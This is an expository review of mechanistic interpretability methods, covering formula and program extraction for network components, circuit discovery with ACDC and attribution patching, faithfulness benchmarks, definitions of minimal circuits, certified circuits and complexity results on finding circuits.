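Symbolic regression searches for a mathematical formula that fits a set of numbers. It works best with few inputs, so Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed the Discrete Transformer in *Weights to Code*. Each of its attention heads copies a value from a single position, and each small MLP usually combines only two numbers. After training, the researchers check whether each head looks back a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest recent value. They then fit a formula to each MLP with PySR, which evolves formulas by mutation and selection and isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

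For the parity of the last two bits, the extracted code simplifies to $x_t+x_{t-1}-2x_tx_{t-1}$, which is correct. The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. They made errors on binary addition (99% accuracy), balanced brackets (98%), binary division by three (67%) and motion in a magnetic field (2%). Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that when a task carries information across a whole sequence, it may need more layers as the sequence grows. This limit on the language probably explains some of the failures.

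They also varied how many numbers each MLP could combine, which helps separate the effects of language and search. The table gives the typical error of the extracted program.

| Numbers combined | Running sum modulo 3 | Dot product of bits modulo 2 | Parity of last three bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.24 | not reported |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.47 |
| 3 | not reported | not reported | 0.000003 |
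| 4 | 0.003 | 0.0008 | 0.002 |

The parity of three bits depends on all three together, and MLPs limited to two numbers failed to learn it in this small network. Allowing four numbers solves that problem but makes the error on the running sum about ten times larger. An MLP with four numbers can do anything an MLP with two can, so the extra error isn't due to a limit on what the language can express. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the larger search space, though the network may also have been harder to train.

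These results apply to networks built to be readable. *SymTorch* (2026) fits formulas to parts of ordinary networks, including the MLP layers of language models. Replacing one to seven layers with formulas made the models 2–19% faster, and the formulas consistently did better than skipping the layers. The formulas are therefore useful substitutes, but a formula can do better than skipping a layer without describing what the layer computes. The comparison also doesn't show whether a better formula would need other operations or just a longer search.

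### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, wrote programs for the attention heads of ordinary language models. For each sentence, a head produces a table $A$ of weights that determine how much each word draws on the others. A Python program receives only the text and has to predict this table. The score is a version of IoU for numbers between 0 and 1, where $\hat A$ is the program's prediction:

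$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,\hat A)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}.$$

Hayes and colleagues had a language model examine a summary of each head's strongest weights, write a program and revise it once. They generated fewer than 4,000 candidate programs for 1,664 heads in four models, at a total cost of about $150, or roughly two candidates and nine cents per head.

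They then tested each head against the programs written for all the other heads in the same model. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 small, another head's program fitted it better than its own. In TinyLlama, a larger model, the figure was 99.9%.

| Model | Heads | Mean IoU of the head's own program | Mean IoU of the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 0.28 | 0.67 |

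(Elsewhere in the paper, the means for the best programs are 0.69 and 0.74.)

This is direct evidence that the search missed better explanations, since all the programs are in Python and a better one could have been written for that head in the same language. The percentages alone exaggerate the problem, because many heads behave alike and a near-copy can beat a head's own program by a tiny margin. But the average gain of 0.39 in TinyLlama is far too large to explain this way. Only about one of TinyLlama's 704 heads was best described by its own program, which is the number expected if the programs had been assigned at random.

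The best program in the collection may still be far from the best possible one. A substantial fraction of heads score below 0.6 even with their best program. Hayes and colleagues suggest more rounds of revision with better feedback. Python can express almost any calculation, so these heads probably score low because the search missed a better program, or because no program short enough to read would fit them well.

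Hayes and colleagues replaced the models' original heads with the programs, starting with the best fits, to check that the programs do more than match the weights. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Replacing only 5–10% of the heads with programs from the wrong category increased it by more than 1,000%.

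Removing heads is a tougher comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs did less damage than removal at every replacement level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues think most of these early heads attend mainly to the first word and contribute little. For such heads, a successful replacement is weak evidence that the program describes them correctly, because the model would have worked about as well without them.

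## Circuit discovery and four meanings of "minimal"

A program can describe what one attention head computes, but not which heads a particular behaviour depends on. Circuit discovery looks for those parts and for the connections, or edges, that carry one component's output to a later one. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges when researchers divide it up in the usual way. Any edge can be in or out of a circuit, so the number of possible circuits has more than 9,000 digits.

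Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that still reproduces the behaviour. Most methods look for it by removing edges one at a time, or by estimating what each removal would do. Both shortcuts can drop important edges and keep unnecessary ones.

### Removing one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the work that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. Their program, ACDC, needs a set of prompts that produce the behaviour and a set of corrupted prompts that don't. For the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the corrupted prompts use three different names, so no name appears twice. ACDC then works as follows:

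1. Run the network on the corrupted prompts and store the value that every edge carries.
2. Run the network on the normal prompts. Starting from the output, take the next edge and replace its value with the stored one.
3. Measure how far the output now is from the full network's output. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
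5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every edge, working back to the input.

Researchers call the replacement in step 2 activation patching. If $G$ is the full network, $H$ the current circuit and $H'$ the circuit without the edge, ACDC removes the edge when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H')-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau.$$

The search is greedy. ACDC visits each edge once, and it never restores an edge it has removed or retests one it has kept.

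One test used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 17. All 68 edges that ACDC kept belonged to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand. That circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction, so ACDC found only about a quarter of it, although it found all five types of component. Some of the other 194 edges may not matter. Conmy and colleagues warn that circuits found by hand probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

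On the name task, one run took eight minutes on a single graphics card and returned nine attention heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

### How the settings change the circuit

The threshold applies to each removal separately, so small losses can add up. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a small transformer that completes Python documentation. With a threshold of 0.095, ACDC kept 34 of 1,377 edges, and the final divergence was 1.2, more than twelve times the threshold. With a threshold of 0.005, it kept 258 edges, and the divergence was 0.33. The larger circuit included a supporting head that the smaller one missed.

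A low threshold also matters for finding components that work against the behaviour. In the name task, some heads lower the score of the correct name. ACDC found these negative heads only at very low thresholds, such as 0.004. At 0.004 it kept 443 edges, including some from heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't listed.

When Conmy and colleagues scored circuits by the network's preference for the right name instead of by KL divergence, ACDC didn't find the negative heads at any threshold. Removing a negative head raises that score, so a circuit without it scores higher than the correct circuit.

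The visiting order matters when either of two components is enough. Suppose a network computes "a or b" as

$$1-\max(0,\;1-a-b),$$

and both inputs are 1. ACDC tests $a$ first and removes it, because $b$ alone keeps the output at 1. It then has to keep $b$. In the opposite order, it would keep $a$ and remove $b$. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer with this structure, and ACDC returned only one of the two inputs. As with Wang and colleagues' two identical circuits, the result is faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism. Order also mattered in a trained model that continues repeated sequences, where visiting the heads of each layer in increasing order gave better circuits.

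The values that replace the removed edges can matter even more. Conmy and colleagues compared two kinds of replacement, corrupted values and zeros, and two metrics, KL divergence and a task-specific score. The table shows how well ACDC recovered the known circuit across thresholds, measured by the area under a curve of true edges found against false edges included, where 1 is perfect recovery.

| Task | Corrupted values, KL | Zeros, KL | Corrupted values, task score | Zeros, task score |
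|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Greater number | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Right name | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Proportion of x's in a list (compiled) | not used | not used | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Reversing a list (compiled) | not used | not used | 0.20 | 1.00 |

For the last two tasks, a tool called Tracr compiled a known program into a transformer, so the true circuit is certain. Using zeros recovered both circuits perfectly, while using corrupted values did poorly on both, especially on reversing a list. With KL divergence, corrupted values did better than zeros on the three language tasks. A researcher studying a new behaviour has no known circuit to compare with, so they can't use a table like this to choose the settings.

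*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) avoids the threshold by scoring each edge by the change in performance when that edge alone is removed. Sun used these scores to compare how Gemma-2-2B, which has over 79,000 edges, adds numbers of different lengths. The 64 combinations of lengths fell into roughly five groups with similar edge rankings. But this method also has trouble with "a or b", because removing either input alone changes nothing, so both score zero.

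### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC runs the network once for every edge, which is slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an internal value changes. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the method to edges.

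Let $M(a)$ be the output score when a component has the value $a$, and let $\delta$ be the change that patching makes to that value. The true effect $\Delta$ and its estimate $\hat\Delta$ are

$$\Delta=M(a+\delta)-M(a),\qquad \hat\Delta=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

The estimate is exact if the output changes in a straight line, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose the output is $2a$, capped at 1, and patching changes $a$ from 1 to 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, so the component is essential. But at $a=1$ the output has levelled off, so the gradient is zero and the estimated effect is zero too.

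A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the normal and corrupted inputs. In this example, the gradient is 0 for half the way and 2 for the other half, so the average is 1, which gives the right answer. Averaging requires extra passes through the network.

Opposing effects can also hide a component. Suppose a head raises the score of the right name by 3 directly and lowers it by 2 through a later head, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but is −3 for the indirect one, the estimated total is 0 and the head appears to do nothing. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, credit the discovery of cancellation errors to János Kramár and colleagues, who developed a corrected method called AtP*.

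Effects can also cancel across prompts if a component helps on some and hurts on others. Taking the absolute value of each prompt's effect before averaging prevents this, but not cancellation within a single prompt.

Zhang and Wang found a clear false negative in GPT-2's circuit for the name task. A layer 4 head known for detecting repeated words had the seventh-largest effect under activation patching. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so a circuit made of the top 20 heads in that ranking would leave it out.

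Their remedy adds a second-order term, which measures how the gradient itself changes along the patch:

$$\hat\Delta_{2}=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. This moved the head up to 12th. Splitting the patch into several smaller steps and correcting each one reduces the error further. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

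| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, right name | 18.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2, greater number | 44.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, right name | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 56.9% |

The correction works well on the name task but hardly helps with facts. A single-step correction can even increase the error, as it did for Pythia-410M on the name task, from 22% to 47%, because the patch was too large for the approximation.

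The size of the second-order term relative to the first estimate can also indicate that the estimate may be inaccurate. At Zhang and Wang's recommended cut-off, this check caught 89% of the estimates in Pythia-410M that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, but only about a third of those had estimates that far off. Researchers can then measure the flagged components directly, which takes much less time than patching every component.

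### What the benchmarks measure

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared circuit discovery methods on a common set of tasks and language models. Their measure of faithfulness is the share of the network's behaviour that a circuit $C$ recovers:

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the preference for the right answer, $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component patched. They build circuits of many sizes and average the distance from perfect faithfulness:

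$$\mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ contains a fraction $k$ of the edges. A score of 0 is best.

Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods were attribution methods and those that use gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a version of EAP-IG had the best average. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists scores between 0.04 and 0.28 for a version of plain EAP on Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.15.

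These averages give little weight to circuits small enough to read. In the formula, circuits with less than 1% of the edges make up only 1% of the range, and ACDC's 68-edge circuit has about 0.2% of GPT-2 small's edges. A method could score well and still be poor at finding small circuits.

Researchers have tried to improve both the scoring and the choice of edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on MIB. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), replaced the usual greedy choice of edges with integer linear programming, which finds the best set for a given list of edge scores but can't recover an important edge that attribution patching has scored near zero. *MechRL* (2026) instead trains a program to choose which edges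 to remove, which found faithful circuits for twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small and for another that it hadn't seen in training.

Faithfulness scores can favour the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same method and checked which behaved better on new examples. KL divergence rated the worse circuit as more faithful in 15.9% of pairs for EAP, 24.4% for EAP-IG and 20.6% for ACDC. These are outscored misses, because the method had produced the better circuit.

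### Four kinds of minimal circuit

A researcher who reports a "minimal" circuit may mean only that removing one particular component would break it, or that no smaller circuit exists anywhere in the network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings. In each case, the circuit must first be faithful:

- **Quasi-minimal:** the circuit has at least one component whose removal breaks it.
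- **Locally minimal:** removing any single component breaks it.
- **Subset-minimal:** no smaller circuit inside it is faithful.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

Their example is a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six nodes. The nodes compute

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0.$$

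The network combines all six nodes with XOR ($\oplus$), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Equal values cancel, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the output is $x_2$. A removed node counts as 0, and a circuit is faithful if it outputs $x_2$ for every input.

| Circuit | Quasi-minimal | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal | Cardinally minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
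| All six nodes | yes | no | no | no |
| $v_1$ to $v_5$ | yes | yes | no | no |
| $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | yes | yes | no | no |
| $v_2, v_4$ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| $v_1$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Hadad and colleagues present $v_1$ to $v_5$ as a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. By their definition it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five nodes changes the output. The full network is a better example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, since removing $v_6$ does not change the output.

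The circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ isn't subset-minimal, because removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which is faithful. The pair $v_2, v_4$ is subset-minimal, because neither node is faithful alone, but it isn't cardinally minimal, because $v_1$ is faithful with only one node. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 are quasi-minimal, 8 locally minimal, 5 subset-minimal and 1 cardinally minimal.

Greedy removal can remove $v_6$, but then removing any other single node breaks the circuit, so it stops at five nodes when one would be enough. This happens in any visiting order, and further passes don't help.

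### How many tests each search needs

Hadad and colleagues describe three greedy procedures. The table gives the number of faithfulness tests for $n$ components and for the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small.

| Procedure | Number of tests | For 32,000 edges | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about $\log_2 n$ | 15 | returns a quasi-minimal circuit |
| One pass | $n$ | 32,000 | reaches a quasi-minimal circuit along the way |
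| Repeated passes | up to $n(n+1)/2$ | 512 million | returns a locally minimal circuit |

The binary search puts the components in a fixed order and removes the first half. If the rest is still faithful, the search removes more, and if not, it removes fewer. It stops when removing one more component would break the circuit. That component makes the circuit quasi-minimal, but the search doesn't show whether the others are needed.

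A single pass can keep a component that becomes unnecessary later. Suppose A adds 1.5 to the output, B subtracts 1, and a circuit counts as faithful if its output is within 1 of the full network's. The search tests A first and keeps it, because removing it changes the output by 1.5. It then removes B, which changes the output by only 1. A could now be removed as well, because the output without both components is 0.5 from the original, but the search would need a second pass to discover this. ACDC makes only one pass. It also compares each circuit with the previous one instead of setting a limit on the total error.

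### When one greedy pass is enough

One pass always ends with a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

To see why, suppose that the final circuit contains a smaller faithful circuit, and that component $c$ belongs only to the larger one. When the search tested $c$, the circuit without $c$ still contained the smaller one. By monotonicity, that circuit was faithful, so the search would have removed $c$. This contradicts $c$ being in the final circuit, so the final circuit contains no smaller faithful circuit.

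The XOR network isn't monotonic, since $v_1$ alone is faithful but $v_1$ and $v_2$ together are not. Real networks can also be non-monotonic when one component cancels another.

Hadad and colleagues get monotonicity by making the test stricter. A circuit must stay faithful for every input in a chosen range and for every value the removed components can take from a second range at least as wide. Once a component is added to the circuit, it takes only the value the network computes, rather than any allowed value. If that value was already allowed, adding the component can't cause a new failure.

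This argument requires that the network be able to produce any mixture of values from different inputs. Taken literally, ordinary layered networks almost never meet this condition. The first layer determines the second, so first-layer values from one image usually can't occur with second-layer values from another. Hadad and colleagues don't report checking the condition in their networks. Monotonicity might still hold without it. If monotonicity fails, greedy removal still returns a faithful circuit, but that circuit is no longer guaranteed to be minimal.

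### A lower bound on the smallest circuit

Even a subset-minimal circuit may be larger than necessary, and no known method finds the smallest circuit quickly in every case. Hadad and colleagues therefore look instead for sets of components that a faithful circuit can't do without.

A set of components is a blocking set if every circuit that leaves out the whole set is unfaithful. Under monotonicity, one test is enough to identify a blocking set: remove the set from the full network and see whether the behaviour breaks. A faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. A collection of components that does so is called a hitting set, and the smallest hitting set for all the blocking sets is a cardinally minimal circuit.

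Suppose the blocking sets found so far are {A} and {B, C}. Any faithful circuit needs A and at least one of B and C, so it has at least two components. If A and B together pass the faithfulness test, they form a smallest possible circuit. If they fail, the search must continue to larger blocking sets, which may raise the lower bound of two.

The bound depends on monotonicity. In the XOR network, removing any one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ breaks the behaviour, so the method would treat each as a blocking set and conclude that every faithful circuit needs all five, although the true minimum is one.

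Blocking sets can also reveal what a minimal circuit leaves out. In the "a or b" network, a circuit with only one of the inputs is minimal in all four senses but omits half of the mechanism. Removing either input alone doesn't change the output, but removing both does, so {a, b} is a blocking set that includes the omitted input.

The number of sets to test grows quickly as networks get larger. A network with 34 components has 6,579 sets of up to three components, while GPT-2 small has about five trillion sets of three edges.

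### Certified circuits in small networks

Most circuit discovery methods check faithfulness on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead used a neural network verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output for every input in a range. They connected the circuit and the full network to a shared input and used the verifier to check whether the two outputs could differ by more than a set tolerance.

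The main experiment used four image networks. One reads handwritten digits (MNIST), one classifies photographs (CIFAR-10), one recognises traffic signs (GTSRB), and one guides an aircraft along a runway (TaxiNet). The components were neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others.

For each batch of three images, they ran one greedy pass in two ways. The first tested faithfulness only on the three images. The second removed a component only if the verifier proved that the circuit stayed faithful for every image in a small neighbourhood around each of the three. They then checked whether the circuits from the first method were also faithful throughout those neighbourhoods.

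| Network | Sampled circuits that held | Components, sampled | Components, certified | Seconds, sampled | Seconds, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 | 180 |

All the certified circuits held because the search had already proved that they would. The sampled circuits' failure rate is more informative, as is the small number of extra components needed to fix them. On MNIST, the certified circuit contained on average about four neurons that the sampled circuit missed, and left out about one that the sampled circuit included.

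The failure rate depends heavily on the test. On MNIST, halving the neighbourhood raised the share of sampled circuits that held from 19% to 46%, and making it five times larger reduced that to zero. The main test required the score for the right class to stay within a fixed distance of the full network's. When the circuit only had to keep at least half of the right class's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits held. Many of the failures in the main test may therefore be score shifts that wouldn't change the network's answer.

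Hadad and colleagues also varied the values that replaced the removed components, allowing any value the network might produce for similar images. Circuits found with zeros or average values held in 33% to 63% of cases. The certified circuits again held every time, and on MNIST they averaged 17 neurons, compared with 20 for circuits found with zeros. Zeros may disturb the network more than realistic values do, which would force the search to keep unnecessary components.

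The hitting-set experiment used 50 single images from MNIST and tested blocking sets of up to three neurons. No certified circuit was smaller than the lower bound, as expected under monotonicity. Some greedy circuits matched the bound, so if monotonicity holds, no smaller faithful circuit exists for those images. Binary search was the fastest method but produced larger circuits, and the hitting-set method was the slowest.

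These networks have between 8 and 72 components. On CIFAR-10, the certified search took about 41 seconds per component. At that rate, one pass over GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges would take 15 days, but each test would be far harder on a network of that size. Hadad and colleagues also note that verifiers still have major difficulties with transformers.

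## What complexity theory says about finding circuits

GPT-2 small has too many possible circuits to check them all, but a large search space doesn't by itself make a problem hard. There are about $10^{81}$ ways to connect 50 towns with 49 roads, yet a program can quickly find the cheapest by repeatedly adding the cheapest road that doesn't close a loop. The last section showed that this kind of greedy search isn't exact for circuits. Computational complexity theory studies whether some other fast method could do better.

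*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies complexity theory to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are components of transformers. Every neuron in one layer of an MLP connects to every neuron in the next. In the simplest version of the problem, a circuit is a set of neurons, a removed neuron counts as zero, and the network's output is 0 or 1. A circuit is "sufficient" if it gives exactly the same output as the full network. The problem is local if the outputs must match on one input or a short list of inputs, and global if they must match on every possible input.

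### A small circuit for one input

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (written P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. All the hardness results in this section depend on that assumption or a stronger one.

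Adolfi and colleagues prove that the following question is NP-complete: does this network have a sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons for this input? Checking a proposed circuit is easy, because a program only has to run it. To show that finding one is hard, they turn a known NP-complete problem into a question about circuits. The known problem, called Clique, asks whether a group of people contains $k$ who are all friends with each other. The network has four layers:

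1. One input neuron, which is on.
2. One neuron for each person, which the input neuron turns on.
3. One neuron for each friendship, which is on only if both friends' neurons are on.
4. One output neuron, which is on if at least $k(k-1)/2$ friendship neurons are on. This is the number of friendships among $k$ people who all know each other.

A circuit that keeps the output on needs the input neuron, the output neuron and $k(k-1)/2$ friendship neurons. If the circuit can have at most $k(k-1)/2+k+2$ neurons, that leaves room for only $k$ people, and $k$ people can have $k(k-1)/2$ friendships only if they are all friends. A quick way to find small circuits would therefore also solve Clique quickly.

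Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat are all friends, Cat is also friends with Dan, and Dan with Eve. For $k=3$, the network has 12 neurons, and the smallest sufficient circuit has eight: the input, the output, Ann, Ben, Cat and their three friendships. A greedy search that tests Ann first removes her, because three friendships remain without her (Ben–Cat, Cat–Dan and Dan–Eve). It then needs all four other people and finishes with nine neurons. If the search starts with Eve and then Dan, it finds the circuit of eight.

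The nine-neuron circuit is subset-minimal, meaning that it contains no smaller sufficient circuit. All the connections in this network are positive, so adding neurons can never turn the output off, and faithfulness is monotonic in the sense of Hadad and colleagues. One greedy pass therefore always finds a subset-minimal circuit, even though this network is used to prove that finding a small circuit is hard.

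### A small circuit for every input

The global question is harder because checking a proposed circuit is no longer easy. An image of 784 black or white pixels has $2^{784}$ possible versions, a number with 237 digits, and a circuit could fail on any of them.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that the global question, whether a small circuit agrees with the network on every input, is complete for a class called $\Sigma_2^p$. Problems in this class involve deciding whether something exists that passes a test in every case. Researchers believe that some of these problems are harder than any in NP, but this is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

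A simplified version of the network in the proof shows the difference between local and global circuits. The network's output is on if any of three neurons is on. The first detects $x$, the second detects "not $x$", and the third detects "$x$ and $y$". The output is always on, because $x$ or "not $x$" is always true. For an input where $x$ is true, the first neuron alone is a sufficient local circuit, but it gives the wrong output whenever $x$ is false. A global circuit needs the first two neurons. With thousands of such neurons, finding the smallest global circuit means finding the smallest set in which at least one neuron is on for every input.

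### Shallow networks and approximate answers

Some hard problems become manageable when one quantity is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the time needed to solve it may grow very quickly with that quantity but grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

Researchers want circuits small enough to read, so a search method that is fast for small circuits would be useful. But trying every set of 10 neurons in a network of 1,000 means testing about $2.6\times10^{23}$ sets, and doubling the size of the network multiplies this by about 1,000. A fixed-parameter algorithm would avoid this growth. Adolfi and colleagues show that the sufficient-circuit question is fixed-parameter intractable, which means that it almost certainly has no such algorithm.

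This remains true when the network's depth, weights, biases, and numbers of inputs and outputs are also small. The friendship network has four layers, one input and one output however many people it represents, so making networks shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. Limiting both depth and width does remove it, but only because that limits the total number of neurons.

Another option is to accept a circuit that is slightly too large. Adolfi and colleagues consider five kinds of approximation:

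- a circuit at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest
- a circuit as close to the smallest size as the user likes, in return for more computing time
- an algorithm that is wrong in only a small number of cases
- a randomised algorithm that is right with high probability
- an algorithm that is always right and usually fast

They report that finding the smallest sufficient circuit resists all five, for one input and for all inputs.

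A rougher guarantee may still be possible. The proof about getting arbitrarily close to the smallest size uses a network where every sufficient circuit has to keep more than half of the neurons that connect to anything. Keeping all of those neurons therefore gives a circuit less than twice the smallest size, so the proof doesn't rule out an algorithm that always gets within a factor of two.

The result is much stronger for the smallest blocking set than for the smallest sufficient circuit. A blocking set, which Adolfi and colleagues call a necessary circuit, is a set of neurons that shares at least one member with every sufficient circuit. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a blocking set within 100 times the smallest size, or within any other constant factor.

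### Counting circuits, and the questions that are easy

If small sufficient circuits were common, a rough search might find one by luck, so Adolfi and colleagues asked how hard it is to count them. Counting them is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist, because anyone who knows the count knows whether it is zero. They prove that counting them for one input is #P-complete, so it is among the hardest counting problems of its kind. Researchers therefore have no quick general way to calculate how likely a search is to succeed by luck.

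The table summarises the main results. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in NP.

| Question | On given inputs | On every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Can removing at most $u$ neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most $u$ neurons produce a chosen output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
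| Is there a blocking set of at most $u$ neurons? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits of at most $u$ neurons are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit of any size | unknown | unknown |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | polynomial time | unknown |

A quasi-minimal circuit, which has at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, is easy to find on given inputs. The full network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't, so if a researcher removes neurons one at a time until none are left, some removal must break a working circuit. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal. The binary search described in the previous section finds such a point without testing every step. The neurons can be removed in any order, so a researcher could start with those that gradients suggest are unimportant. This may give a smaller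 circuit but doesn't guarantee one.

Some questions about individual neurons are easy too. A program can quickly find every neuron that fires for all the images in one set and for none in another, because it can check each neuron separately. The difficulty comes from choosing combinations of neurons.

One question about combinations of neurons is also manageable if researchers can narrow down the candidates. Suppose they want to know whether a behaviour would survive no matter which neurons in a set of 20 are removed. They would have to test about a million subsets, however large the rest of the network is. Such a test could reveal backup components like those Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, provided those components are in the set.

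### Does this explain ACDC's results?

ACDC, which removes one edge at a time, runs in polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues infer that it probably can't solve the problems they prove hard, such as finding a minimal sufficient circuit, but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They use this to explain why circuit discovery often returns circuits that are unfaithful on new inputs or contain unnecessary parts, and why its results vary so much between tasks and settings.

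The first step is sound if "minimal" means "smallest". If P ≠ NP, neither ACDC nor any other polynomial-time method can always find the smallest circuit. But the hardness proof for minimal circuits covers only the version with a size limit, and ACDC has no size limit. As the table shows, nobody has settled how hard it is to find a minimal circuit of any size.

The link to quasi-minimal circuits is plausible but unproven. A greedy pass with a fixed test of faithfulness passes through a quasi-minimal circuit but may not end on one. In the earlier example where A and B partly cancel, the search ends with A alone, although A is no longer needed. If the network has no other components, this final circuit isn't quasi-minimal. ACDC also doesn't use a fixed test, because it compares each circuit with the previous one.

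Computational complexity only partly explains why circuits look faithful on test data and fail elsewhere. Even with unlimited time, a search for the smallest circuit that is faithful on 100 test sentences could find one that fails on the next sentence, because the search didn't test circuits on that sentence.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example about inputs instead of circuits. A digit classifier reads an image as 16 blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks are enough to reproduce every prediction, but 15 are needed for all 4.3 billion combinations of block values. Both numbers are exact minimums, so the gap comes entirely from which images each one covers.

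The certified circuits in the previous section support the same conclusion, since they differed from the sampled ones only in the test of faithfulness. Certifying took about 2,000 to 18,000 times as long as sampling. Complexity theory helps explain why it takes so much longer, and so why most researchers test only a sample.

The theory explains less of the variation between runs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which paraphrasing the prompts for the same behaviour markedly changed the circuits found by EAP-IG, one of the gradient methods from the previous section. A search that stops at one of many imperfect circuits could produce this variation, but so could an exact search if several circuits had nearly equal scores.

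### Worst cases and trained networks

The proofs show only that no quick algorithm can guarantee finding the smallest circuit in every network. The networks in the proofs encode puzzles about friendships and were not produced by training. A quick search might still find the smallest circuit in every network that researchers study, and the proofs don't show that any particular search has failed.

Adolfi and colleagues reply that so little is known about trained networks that it makes sense to ask first which problems are solvable without extra assumptions. They also argue that the poor results of existing methods suggest that real problems are at least as hard as the theory implies. The first argument is a good reason to study worst cases, but it doesn't show that the conclusions apply to trained networks. The second is weaker, because a method can also return a bad circuit when it tests too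 few inputs or estimates an effect badly.

The result about algorithms that are rarely wrong partly answers the objection, since it means that the hard cases aren't just a few unusual networks. But the result is about errors across all possible networks, so an algorithm could be wrong about many of them and still be right about the trained ones.

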